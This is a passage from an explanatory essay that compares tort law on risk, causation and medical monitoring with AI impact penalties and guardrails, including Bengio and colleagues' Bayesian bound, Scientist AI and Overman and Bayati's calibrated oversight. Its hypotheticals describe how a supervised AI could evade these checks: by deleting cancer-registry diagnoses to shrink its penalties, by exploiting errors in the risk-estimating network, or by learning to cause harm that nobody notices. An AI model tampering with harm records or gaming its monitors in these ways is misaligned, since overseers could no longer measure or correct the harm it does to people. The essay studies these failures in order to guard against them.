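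American states remain divided over such claims. Jenner & Block's *Vermont Joins Growing Number of States Allowing Medical Monitoring* lists eleven other jurisdictions that allow them without a present injury, including New Jersey, California and Pennsylvania. The New Hampshire Supreme Court rejected them in 2023, as NHPR's *NH Supreme Court rules against medical monitoring for people exposed to toxins* (2023) reported. The court held that a greater risk of harm is not an injury in a negligence case, according to Inside Class Actions' *New Hampshire Supreme Court Rejects Medical Monitoring Claims* (2023), which names seven states with the same rule. One is New York, although the court in *Ayers* had relied partly on a 1984 New York decision in favour of monitoring.

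More recently, the law firm Dechert (2025) reported a decision that refused monitoring costs under Colorado law to a plaintiff without a physical injury. A federal court had predicted in 1991 that Colorado would probably allow such claims. In the later case, the plaintiff argued that absorbing a chemical was itself bodily harm, but the court required allegations of a change in the body's structure or function.

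New Jersey has also narrowed its own rule. In *Sinclair v. Merck* (2008), its Supreme Court denied medical monitoring to healthy people who had taken a painkiller, because the state's product liability statute requires a physical injury. That statute excludes pollution cases, so *Ayers* would still be the better guide for the solvent case.

Judges who reject monitoring worry about how many people could claim it. In 2020 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a proposed fund to monitor Chicago residents for the effects of lead in their water pipes. The Washington Legal Foundation (2023), an advocacy group that supports such rulings, quotes the court's concern about "unlimited and unpredictable liability".

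### Paying for the risk itself

The philosopher David McCarthy argues that people should be liable for imposing risks. He holds that everyone has a right not to have risks of harm imposed on them, and that anyone who infringes this right owes compensation, other things being equal. An impact penalty is similar in that it penalizes an AI for raising a risk. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend McCarthy's theory against legal scholars, including Perry, who think it conflicts with negligence law.

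Courts hardly ever award damages for risk alone, but McCarthy argues that compensation for risk can take several forms. Under the Direct Payment rule, the person who imposes a risk pays its expected cost at once. Under the Natural Lottery rule, that person pays the full cost of the harm if it happens and nothing otherwise. This guarantee of full payment already compensates people for the risk, so ordinary negligence law can be consistent with McCarthy's theory. Under the Risk Proportionality rule, people who suffer the harm receive a share of its cost equal to the defendant's share of the total risk.

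Suppose each case of a cancer does $1 million of harm, and 400 of the town's 10,000 residents develop it, 300 of them because of the solvent.

| Rule and estimate | Who receives money | Payment to each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct Payment, agent's estimate | Every resident | $2,000 | $20 million |
| Direct Payment, toxicologist's estimate | Every resident | $12,000 | $120 million |
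| Risk Proportionality, cohort's frequency | All 400 patients | $750,000 | $300 million |
| Natural Lottery | The 300 whom the solvent made ill | $1 million | $300 million |

Direct Payment can happen on the day of the discharge, but the total then depends on whose estimate the company uses. Risk Proportionality can wait for better evidence. Natural Lottery doesn't require a probability, but it requires identifying the 300 people whom the solvent made ill, which nobody can do.

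Handfield and Pisciotta think Direct Payment is most attractive when money paid after the harm would come too late to help. In their example, researchers accidentally expose a hospital visitor to radiation, which slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. No sum could compensate her once she is dying, but she might have accepted a modest payment to run the risk.

In a case that *Ayers* discusses, a federal court in Massachusetts rejected payments for risk, objecting that they would give far too little to people who develop cancer and a windfall to those who don't. In the solvent example, a resident with cancer would receive $12,000 for a loss of $1 million, and each of the 9,600 healthy residents would receive the same amount. The healthy residents may also have lost nothing, as Rowe argues and a Jotwell review of an earlier article by Oberdiek suggests.

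McCarthy's theory leaves open whose probability should count. He would hold people liable only if they knew or ought to have known that they were imposing a risk, but Handfield and Pisciotta take no position on whether this condition is necessary. They also point out that a theory of risk needs a baseline. When a hang-glider lands in a field where someone is walking, either could be said to have created the danger. They suggest a baseline in which nobody is careless, to match negligence law. A careful discharge that slightly raised the risk of cancer would then impose no risk, but an impact penalty measured against inaction would still apply.

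### The different probabilities in a lawsuit

A court may have to answer several questions about the same exposure, and each calls for a different probability.

| Question | Whose probability | At what time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Was the defendant careless? | A reasonable person's, in the defendant's position | When the defendant acted |
| Should the manufacturer have warned of the danger? (*Feldman*) | An expert's, from information that was reasonably obtainable | When it distributed the product |
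| The same question for asbestos (*Beshada*) | Nobody's, because the law assumes that the manufacturer knew | The danger as known at trial |
| Did the exposure cause this person's disease? | The jury's, based on expert evidence | At trial, about the past |
| Can a healthy person recover for an increased risk? (*Mauro*) | The jury's, based on expert evidence that she will probably fall ill | At trial, about the future |
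| Should the defendant pay for medical monitoring? (*Ayers*) | Medical experts', with no fixed minimum | At trial, about the future |

None of these questions depends on the defendant's own estimate, although that estimate can be evidence. Lederle's 1962 letter hurt the company's case because it showed that Lederle already knew of the danger.

### Checking an action and penalizing it afterwards

Designers can calculate an impact penalty before an AI acts, to decide whether to allow the action. They can also calculate it during training, after seeing what earlier actions did.

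A check before the act resembles the negligence question because both rely on what a careful evaluator could know at the time, so both would use the toxicologist's 0.022. The evaluator has an advantage over a jury because the evaluator doesn't yet know the outcome, while a jury knows that somebody has fallen ill and has to put that knowledge aside when it decides whether the company was careless.

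An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, resembles the check even more closely. In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), which *Ayers* describes, a company was discharging iron ore waste into the air and Lake Superior. A federal appeals court could not find that harm was more likely than not, but it still required the company to reduce the hazard on reasonable terms because doctors had reasonable grounds for concern about the waste. So the 50% standard for damages need not apply to prevention. An impact penalty likewise stops the solvent even when each resident will probably stay healthy.

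A penalty applied in training, after the outcomes are known, resembles the trial. The designers can use the cohort's 0.040 if they can wait for it or find a faster substitute. They then face the disagreement between *Beshada* and *Feldman* and must decide whether to penalize the AI for a danger that nobody could have foreseen.

Suppose one new solvent in ten raises a resident's risk of cancer by 0.150 and the others are harmless, but nobody yet has reason to suspect new solvents. Each discharge is worth 10. If the designers follow *Feldman* and excuse unknowable dangers, the penalty is zero and the AI learns to discharge every new solvent. If they follow *Beshada*, the penalty is 150 for one discharge in ten, or 15 on average. A discharge is then worth −5 on average, so the AI learns to hold new solvents back. Once people know how often new solvents turn out to be dangerous, a reasonable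 evaluator would estimate that each one raises the risk by 0.015, and the two rules would give the same average penalty.

*Beshada* therefore seems the better model for training, at least for dangers that come to light. The main objection is that it is unfair to punish someone for not knowing what no one could have known, but this matters less if the penalty is meant to change later behaviour rather than to assign blame.

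### Where the comparison with courts fails

Courts compensate people as well as deter wrongdoing, but an impact penalty only lowers the AI's score. Much of the argument in *Beshada* was that innocent workers should not bear the cost of their illnesses alone. That argument gives designers no reason to penalize an AI for unknowable dangers, because the town receives nothing when they do. The court's argument about safety research still applies if the AI can do research or ask for it. The lack of compensation also removes an objection to penalizing risk. Nobody receives a penalty of 12, so it can't be a windfall for people who stay healthy or inadequate payment for people who get cancer.

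A court also hears only a few disputes, because someone first has to fall ill or learn of an exposure, suspect the cause, and find a lawyer and experts. The jury can then spend weeks on a single chemical. An AI that runs a plant might adjust its valves thousands of times a day, and a penalty needs a value of P for every adjustment. The judges in *Beshada* thought finding out what was knowable would be too expensive even for one trial. Designers could have experts examine one action in a hundred, chosen at random, and multiply any penalty by 100. The average penalty would stay the same, but 99 of every 100 harmful actions would go ahead unexamined. If experts examined only actions that had led to complaints, as courts do, training might teach the AI to cause harm that people don't notice.

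The last difference is that training changes the AI, including whatever it uses to estimate risks, whereas the court in *Vaughan* could reject Menlove's judgement without changing how he thought. Suppose designers train two versions of the plant's AI, one that estimates a risk of 0.012 for the solvent and one that estimates 0.022. Each uses its own estimate to decide whether to discharge the solvent.

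| Penalty used in training | Score of the version that estimates 0.012 | Score of the version that estimates 0.022 | Version that training favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-assessed | +8 (discharges) | 0 (holds back) | 0.012 |
| Based on the cohort's frequency | −20 (discharges) | 0 (holds back) | 0.022 |

A self-assessed penalty rewards the version that underestimates the danger, while a penalty based on what happened rewards the version whose estimate is closer to the truth. But a third version that estimated 0.100 for every solvent would also hold this solvent back and score 0. To distinguish the third version from the second, the designers would have to include harmless solvents in the training, so that the AI loses 10 units each time it is too cautious.

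## Bounding and calibrating an estimate against the unknown true risk

Nobody knows the cohort's frequency on the day of the discharge, but two methods use estimates available by then and still offer a guarantee about the world. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use a set of plausible theories to derive an upper limit on the true probability of harm. Overman and Bayati base their penalty on scores from outside overseers and adjust its weight after each action according to how much harm the action did.

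### An upper limit from plausible theories

For Bengio and colleagues, a theory is a complete hypothesis about how the world produces data. It assigns a probability to every possible observation and a probability of harm to every possible action. One theory is true, but nobody knows which. Each theory has a prior probability before any data arrive. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's probability by the probability the theory assigned to that observation, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The new figure is the theory's posterior probability.

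The usual estimate of a risk is the average over all theories, weighted by their posteriors. This average can be much too low if the true theory gives a high risk but has a small posterior. Designers could instead use the highest risk that any theory gives, but some theory will always predict disaster. Designers need a way to discard implausible theories without discarding the true one.

This is possible because the true theory generates the data, so the data are unlikely to count heavily against it. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01. It assigns a 0.4 probability to a positive result on a laboratory test, and every other theory assigns 0.2. The inverse of the true theory's posterior starts at 1/0.01 = 100 and rises when the theory loses credibility.

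| Test result | Probability under the true theory | New posterior of the true theory | Inverse posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 0.4 | 0.0198 | 50.5 |
| Negative | 0.6 | 0.0075 | 133 |

The average inverse after the test is 0.4 × 50.5 + 0.6 × 133 = 100, the same as before. This happens for any test. After a result z, the inverse posterior is

Σ P(j) P_j(z) / (P(true) × P_true(z))

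Here P(j) is the probability of theory j before the test, P_j(z) is the probability that theory j gives to the result, and the sum is over all theories. To find the average, we multiply by P_true(z), which cancels, and sum over the possible results. Each theory's probabilities for the results sum to 1, so only 1/P(true) remains. The average can fall if the true theory rules out some results that other theories allow, but it can't rise.

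Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse posterior to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever rising twentyfold, an investor could buy at the start, sell if it reached that level, and profit on average. The chance must therefore be at most 1 in 20. Ville's inequality generalizes this to any δ (delta) between 0 and 1, so the inverse posterior has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. With a prior of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the posterior has at least a 95% probability of never falling below 0.0005, however long the system collects data.

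The system can now keep a credible set of theories. It ranks theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α (alpha) of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. Any theory with a posterior of at least α qualifies, because the combined posterior can't exceed 1. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, here 0.0005, then with probability at least 95% the set contains the true theory at every step. Whenever the set contains the true theory, the true probability of harm can't exceed the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set gives.

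Suppose α is 0.0004, and there are four theories about the solvent. They agree that a resident's risk without the discharge is 0.010.

| Theory | Posterior | Risk with discharge | In the credible set? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly harmless | 0.9000 | 0.012 | Yes |
| Moderately harmful | 0.0990 | 0.022 | Yes |
| Very harmful | 0.0008 | 0.040 | Yes |
| Extremely harmful | 0.0002 | 0.500 | No |

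The average risk is about 0.013, which gives a penalty of 3, so the AI discharges the solvent. The highest risk in the set is 0.040, which gives a penalty of 30, so the AI does not discharge it. If the solvent is very harmful, the higher estimate is right, even though that theory has a posterior below 1 in 1,000 given the data.

The guarantee covers every action at once, so an AI can compare a hundred disposal plans and choose the one with the lowest limit without weakening the guarantee. The guarantee also holds when the AI's choices affect which data it sees. Bengio and colleagues have a simpler rule for independent samples from a fixed source, which uses the risk under the theory with the largest product of posterior and risk. This works once the true theory has the highest posterior, but their result doesn't show how much data that takes. In the table, the rule selects the nearly harmless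 theory and its risk of 0.012.

### The cost of caution

Bengio and colleagues tested their limits on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among arms with unknown rewards. Their bandit had 10 arms and exploded if a reward exceeded a certain level, which ended the episode. The most rewarding arms were therefore the most dangerous. Each arm had 10 visible features, and a hidden list of 10 zeros and ones determined which features added to the reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists corresponded to a theory, and all the theories had the same prior. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each.

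Before each choice, a guardrail rejected every arm whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeded a threshold. If it rejected them all, the episode ended.

| How the guardrail estimated the risk | Result |
| --- | --- |
| From the true theory | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 0.1 |
| Posterior average | No explosions at low thresholds, frequent ones at higher thresholds, and generally less reward than with the true theory |
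| Highest risk in the credible set, α near 0 | Few explosions and little reward, because it rejected almost every arm |
| Highest risk in the credible set, α near 1 | Frequent explosions, because it rarely rejected an arm |
| Highest risk in the credible set, α in between | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| The simpler rule for independent samples | About as cautious as the credible set with α near 0 |

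Even the guardrail that used the true theory failed to protect the agent at a threshold of 0.1, because small risks accumulate. An agent that takes a 0.1 risk of an explosion at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of causing one. A plant that discharges something every day would have the same problem, even with perfect risk estimates.

The cautious guardrail was most useful at values of α that were too high for a strong guarantee. Each theory had a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. Above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. At larger values of α, the bound held far more often than the theorem required, but mostly because it held for fairly safe arms. For arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5, the guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk. A high success rate across all actions can therefore hide failures on the dangerous ones.

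### When the true theory is missing

The argument requires the true theory to have a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues use a fair coin to show what can go wrong otherwise. They consider only two theories, one biased toward heads and the other equally biased toward tails. The posterior keeps swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other, although both are wrong. In the solvent example, if no theory allows for a reaction between the solvent and another pollutant in the river, the highest risk estimate from any theory in the set could be well below the true risk.

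If the true theory is so complicated that its prior is one in a billion, α has to be below 0.00000000005, and a set with such a low cutoff could include many strange theories, some of which predict that painting a fence will kill people. Designers also can't check whether α is small enough, because that depends on the prior of a theory they can't identify. The guarantee is about the objective risk, but it holds only if the designers' prior gives the true theory enough probability.

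Calculating the posteriors exactly is impractical for realistic theories, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to approximate them. They ask how designers could stop an agent from learning to exploit the network's errors. An AI that searched for plans with a low estimated limit could exploit those errors, because the guarantee covers only the exact limit.

### Harm and recorded harm

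Suppose one theory predicts which residents develop cancer, and another predicts which residents the town's cancer registry lists. As long as the registry is accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish between them. Their predictions differ only for actions that would make the registry wrong. If the AI discharges the solvent and deletes the diagnoses, the registry theory predicts no harm.

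Once the AI has tampered with the registry, the data favour the wrong theory. Suppose each theory starts with a posterior of 0.5, and after the AI's deletions the registry shows no cancers among 200 exposed residents. Under the cancer theory, with a risk of 0.040, this record had a probability of 0.96²⁰⁰, or about 0.0003. Under the registry theory, which includes the deletions, it had a probability of 1. The cancer theory's posterior falls to about 0.0003, and it drops out of a credible set with α = 0.0004. The highest risk in the set then no longer reflects the cancers. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that the true theory generates the data, and the cancer theory no longer describes what appears in the registry.

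Bengio and colleagues have a partial solution. Until the registry first fails, a small enough α will very probably keep both theories in the set. If tampering is also a harm under the cancer theory, at least one theory in the set will assign a high risk to any plan to tamper, so the guardrail will reject the plan. This could stop the first act of tampering, but it gives little protection if one succeeds.

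### Later versions of the guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) develops the idea into a proposal for Scientist AI, a system that predicts but has no goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action leads to harm, and reject the action if the probability is too high. According to the paper, these estimates become undefined when the scenario has a probability of practically zero, and the guardrail could reject such queries too.

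*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal version, in which the guardrail decides whether to release the predictor's own answers. The guardrail compares the probability of a harmful event if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds it. This is a probability shift with withholding as the baseline, but the guardrail measures it in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and counts only increases. If we treat the solvent discharge as the release, the agent's estimate gives an increase of 0.18, the toxicologist's gives 0.80 and the cohort's frequency gives 1.42.

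For small risks, the increase in log-odds depends mainly on the relative risk, as the doubling test does. Suppose the guardrail rejects any action that at least doubles the odds, which is an increase of 0.69 in log-odds. It would reject the earlier discharge that raised the risk of a rare cancer from 0.0001 to 0.0003, but allow the one that raised the risk of a common disease from 0.30 to 0.35. The linear impact penalty does the opposite. The log-odds measure suits a single catastrophic event better than a common disease, and Bengio and colleagues are mainly concerned with catastrophes.

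The 2026 paper's guarantee is also relative to a different probability, the posterior given the available data, which is a form of evidential risk. It excludes harms that result from too little data. The guardrail uses the predictor's single estimate of that posterior, not the highest risk in a credible set. With the four theories about the solvent, the average risk of 0.013 raises the log-odds by only 0.27, so the discharge would pass.

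Bengio and colleagues also address whether the predictor might understate risks to further a goal. Its training never rewards it for what happens after people use its predictions, so it has no direct incentive to mislead them. They prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers: the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy before training, and the most that training can multiply that fraction. If the fraction were one in a million and training could multiply it by 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that both numbers should be small but acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. They also note that many releases, each acceptable alone, could add up to a large risk. Ten discharges that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.18 would multiply the odds by about six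 if the increases added up.

Guardrails that rely on prediction have had mixed results in experiments with current language models. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models predict the consequences of an agent's next action. When the guardrail blocked actions with predicted violations until the agent revised them, safety scores on digital tasks rose by about 3 to 10 points out of 100 for all four agents tested, though one agent's task completion fell by 8 points. On simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for one agent but fell for the other three. Blocking also meant processing about six times as much text on the digital tasks and three times as much on the household tasks.

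The predictions were often accurate overall but missed many of the risky cases, and they became less reliable further into the future. High accuracy means little when harm is rare. If 10 actions in 1,000 are risky, a model that labels every action safe is 99% accurate but detects none of the risky ones. Some of the safety gains persisted even when Zhao and colleagues corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come from making an agent reconsider rather than from the forecast.

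### Adjusting the weight after each action

Overman and Bayati's method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, doesn't try to find the true theory. Several overseers outside the agent score each available action a in situation s, and the penalty adds up how far their scores differ from their scores for a cautious baseline action a₀:

Δ(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

Here q_i is the score from overseer i, which replaces the Q-value in attainable utility preservation. The agent picks the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is now its own score for the action before any penalty. After the action, someone observes a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 means no harm, and the system updates the weight:

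λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − α)

The step size η (eta) sets how quickly the weight changes. In this formula, α is the target for the average loss and is unrelated to the credible set's cutoff. The rule comes from conformal decision theory, a method for keeping the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a target without assuming anything about how situations arise.

With α = 0.05, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.95η, and an action without a loss lowers it by 0.05η. One loss therefore offsets 19 safe steps. If λ ends where it started and every loss is 0 or 1, exactly one step in 20 did harm. More generally, adding up the updates over T steps gives

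average loss = α + (λ at the end − λ at the start)/(ηT)

The average can stay far above α only if λ keeps rising. Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline action never causes a loss and that the overseers' total penalty for every other action is above zero. In their finite setting, the agent therefore always takes the baseline action once λ passes some threshold, so λ can't rise much further. If that threshold is 1, λ starts at 0, η = 0.1, and the target α is 0.05, the average loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.16 after 100 steps and 0.051 after 10,000.

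### Results in text games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions for their value in the game. Five overseers, all running on the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the actions for harm, honesty, respect for autonomy, fairness and loyalty. The loss was the number of ethical violations beyond the minimum available at that point, and the baseline action was one with the fewest violations. They ran each setting 10 times in each of two games, with 100 steps per run.

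| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the baseline action | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates were close to the targets, though slightly too high when the target was 5%. Overman and Bayati attribute the excess in the first game to the short runs. In that game, the agent with a 15% target earned about as much reward as the unrestricted agent. In *Pendragon Rising*, the agent with the same target earned about a fifth less than the unrestricted one. Violation rates were also close to the targets in an experiment with a coding agent.

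The games were unusually favourable to the method because another set of calls to Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations immediately, so the controller learned right away whether an action was wrong. The same counts determined both the loss and the safest action, which served as the baseline. Nobody at the chemical plant could supply an immediate count of cancers.

### What the outcomes correct

The losses change λ but not the overseers' scores. Suppose the overseers' penalty is 0.002 for a solvent that causes cancer and 0.012 for a harmless one, and discharging either is worth 10 more than doing nothing. As cancers appear, λ rises. The AI stops discharging the harmless solvent when λ reaches about 833, but continues discharging the harmful one until λ reaches 5,000. The town is eventually safe, but the plant has lost the use of both solvents, and the overseers still rate the harmless one as riskier.

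Overman and Bayati show that accurate scores reduce this drawback. A weight is large enough to rule out every harmful action if it equals the largest advantage any action has over the baseline, divided by the smallest penalty for a harmful action. If that penalty would be 0.012 without scoring errors, and the overseers' errors add up to at most 0.005, the penalty could be as low as 0.002, because the errors affect the scores for both the action and the baseline. The weight needed could then rise from 833 to 5,000. If the overseers give a harmful action the same scores as the baseline, no weight will rule it out.

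If the conditions hold, the rule controls the average violation rate even when the overseers' scores are poor, and the errors reduce the agent's reward. A violation rate close to the target is therefore weak evidence that the overseers understand the risks.

A target can also allow more harm when conditions improve. Overman and Bayati compared their method, which adjusts the weight, with a fixed weight in a grid world where animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Both agents did harm on about 23% of steps overall, but the one with the adjustable weight earned more reward (70 versus 62). It did less harm in one 70-step summer walk (61 versus 88). In a winter walk, it explored more and did more harm (55 versus 19). The extra harm was consistent with its target because the loss depended on whether a step harmed any animal, not on how many it harmed.

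### Slow diseases and single disasters

The basic method requires someone to observe the loss after every action. If losses arrive up to D steps late, the limit on the average loss rises by D/T, where T is the number of steps taken. This increase is small if D is a few hours. If cancers take 30 years to appear, the plant would have to run for 600 years before the delay added less than 0.05 to the limit. The weight would also stay at its starting value for the first 30 years, because no losses would have arrived to change it.

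Random errors in the observed losses have less effect as the number of steps grows if they average out to zero, but the effect of consistent errors remains. If the cancer registry records only half of the harm, the system can meet a recorded target of 0.05 while the true average is 0.10. Deleting diagnoses would lower an AI's future penalties, so this method also depends on an accurate record of harm that the AI hasn't tampered with.

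The average loss also doesn't depend on when the harm occurs. After 190 safe steps, an agent with a 5% target could cause harm ten times in a row and still have an average loss of 0.05. With η = 0.1, those safe steps would also have lowered λ by 0.95, so the agent would be least restricted after a long period without harm. The basic rule even lets λ fall below zero, which would reward the agent for choosing actions that concerned the overseers. Designers can prevent this by keeping λ at or above zero.

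A single irreversible disaster in 10,000 steps gives an average loss of 0.0001, far below any of the targets in the games. The weight would rise after the disaster, too late to prevent it. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions for those.

Another conformal method, *CORA* (2026), avoids the wait by using past cases. It is a safeguard for agents that operate mobile apps, and it gives each action a risk score and allows only those at or below a threshold. The designers choose the threshold in advance, using n past actions with known outcomes. They pick the highest one at which the number of harmful past actions allowed, plus one, is at most α(n + 1). With α = 0.05 and 199 past actions, the threshold can allow at most 9 harmful ones. The expected share of new actions that are both harmful and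 allowed is then at most 5%, although harmful actions can make up more than 5% of those allowed.

For the solvent, designers could use decades of records from other towns instead of waiting for new cancers. But the guarantee requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that nothing but their order distinguishes them. An AI that searched for unusual mixtures with low risk scores would break this condition, because the past cases did not come from such a search.
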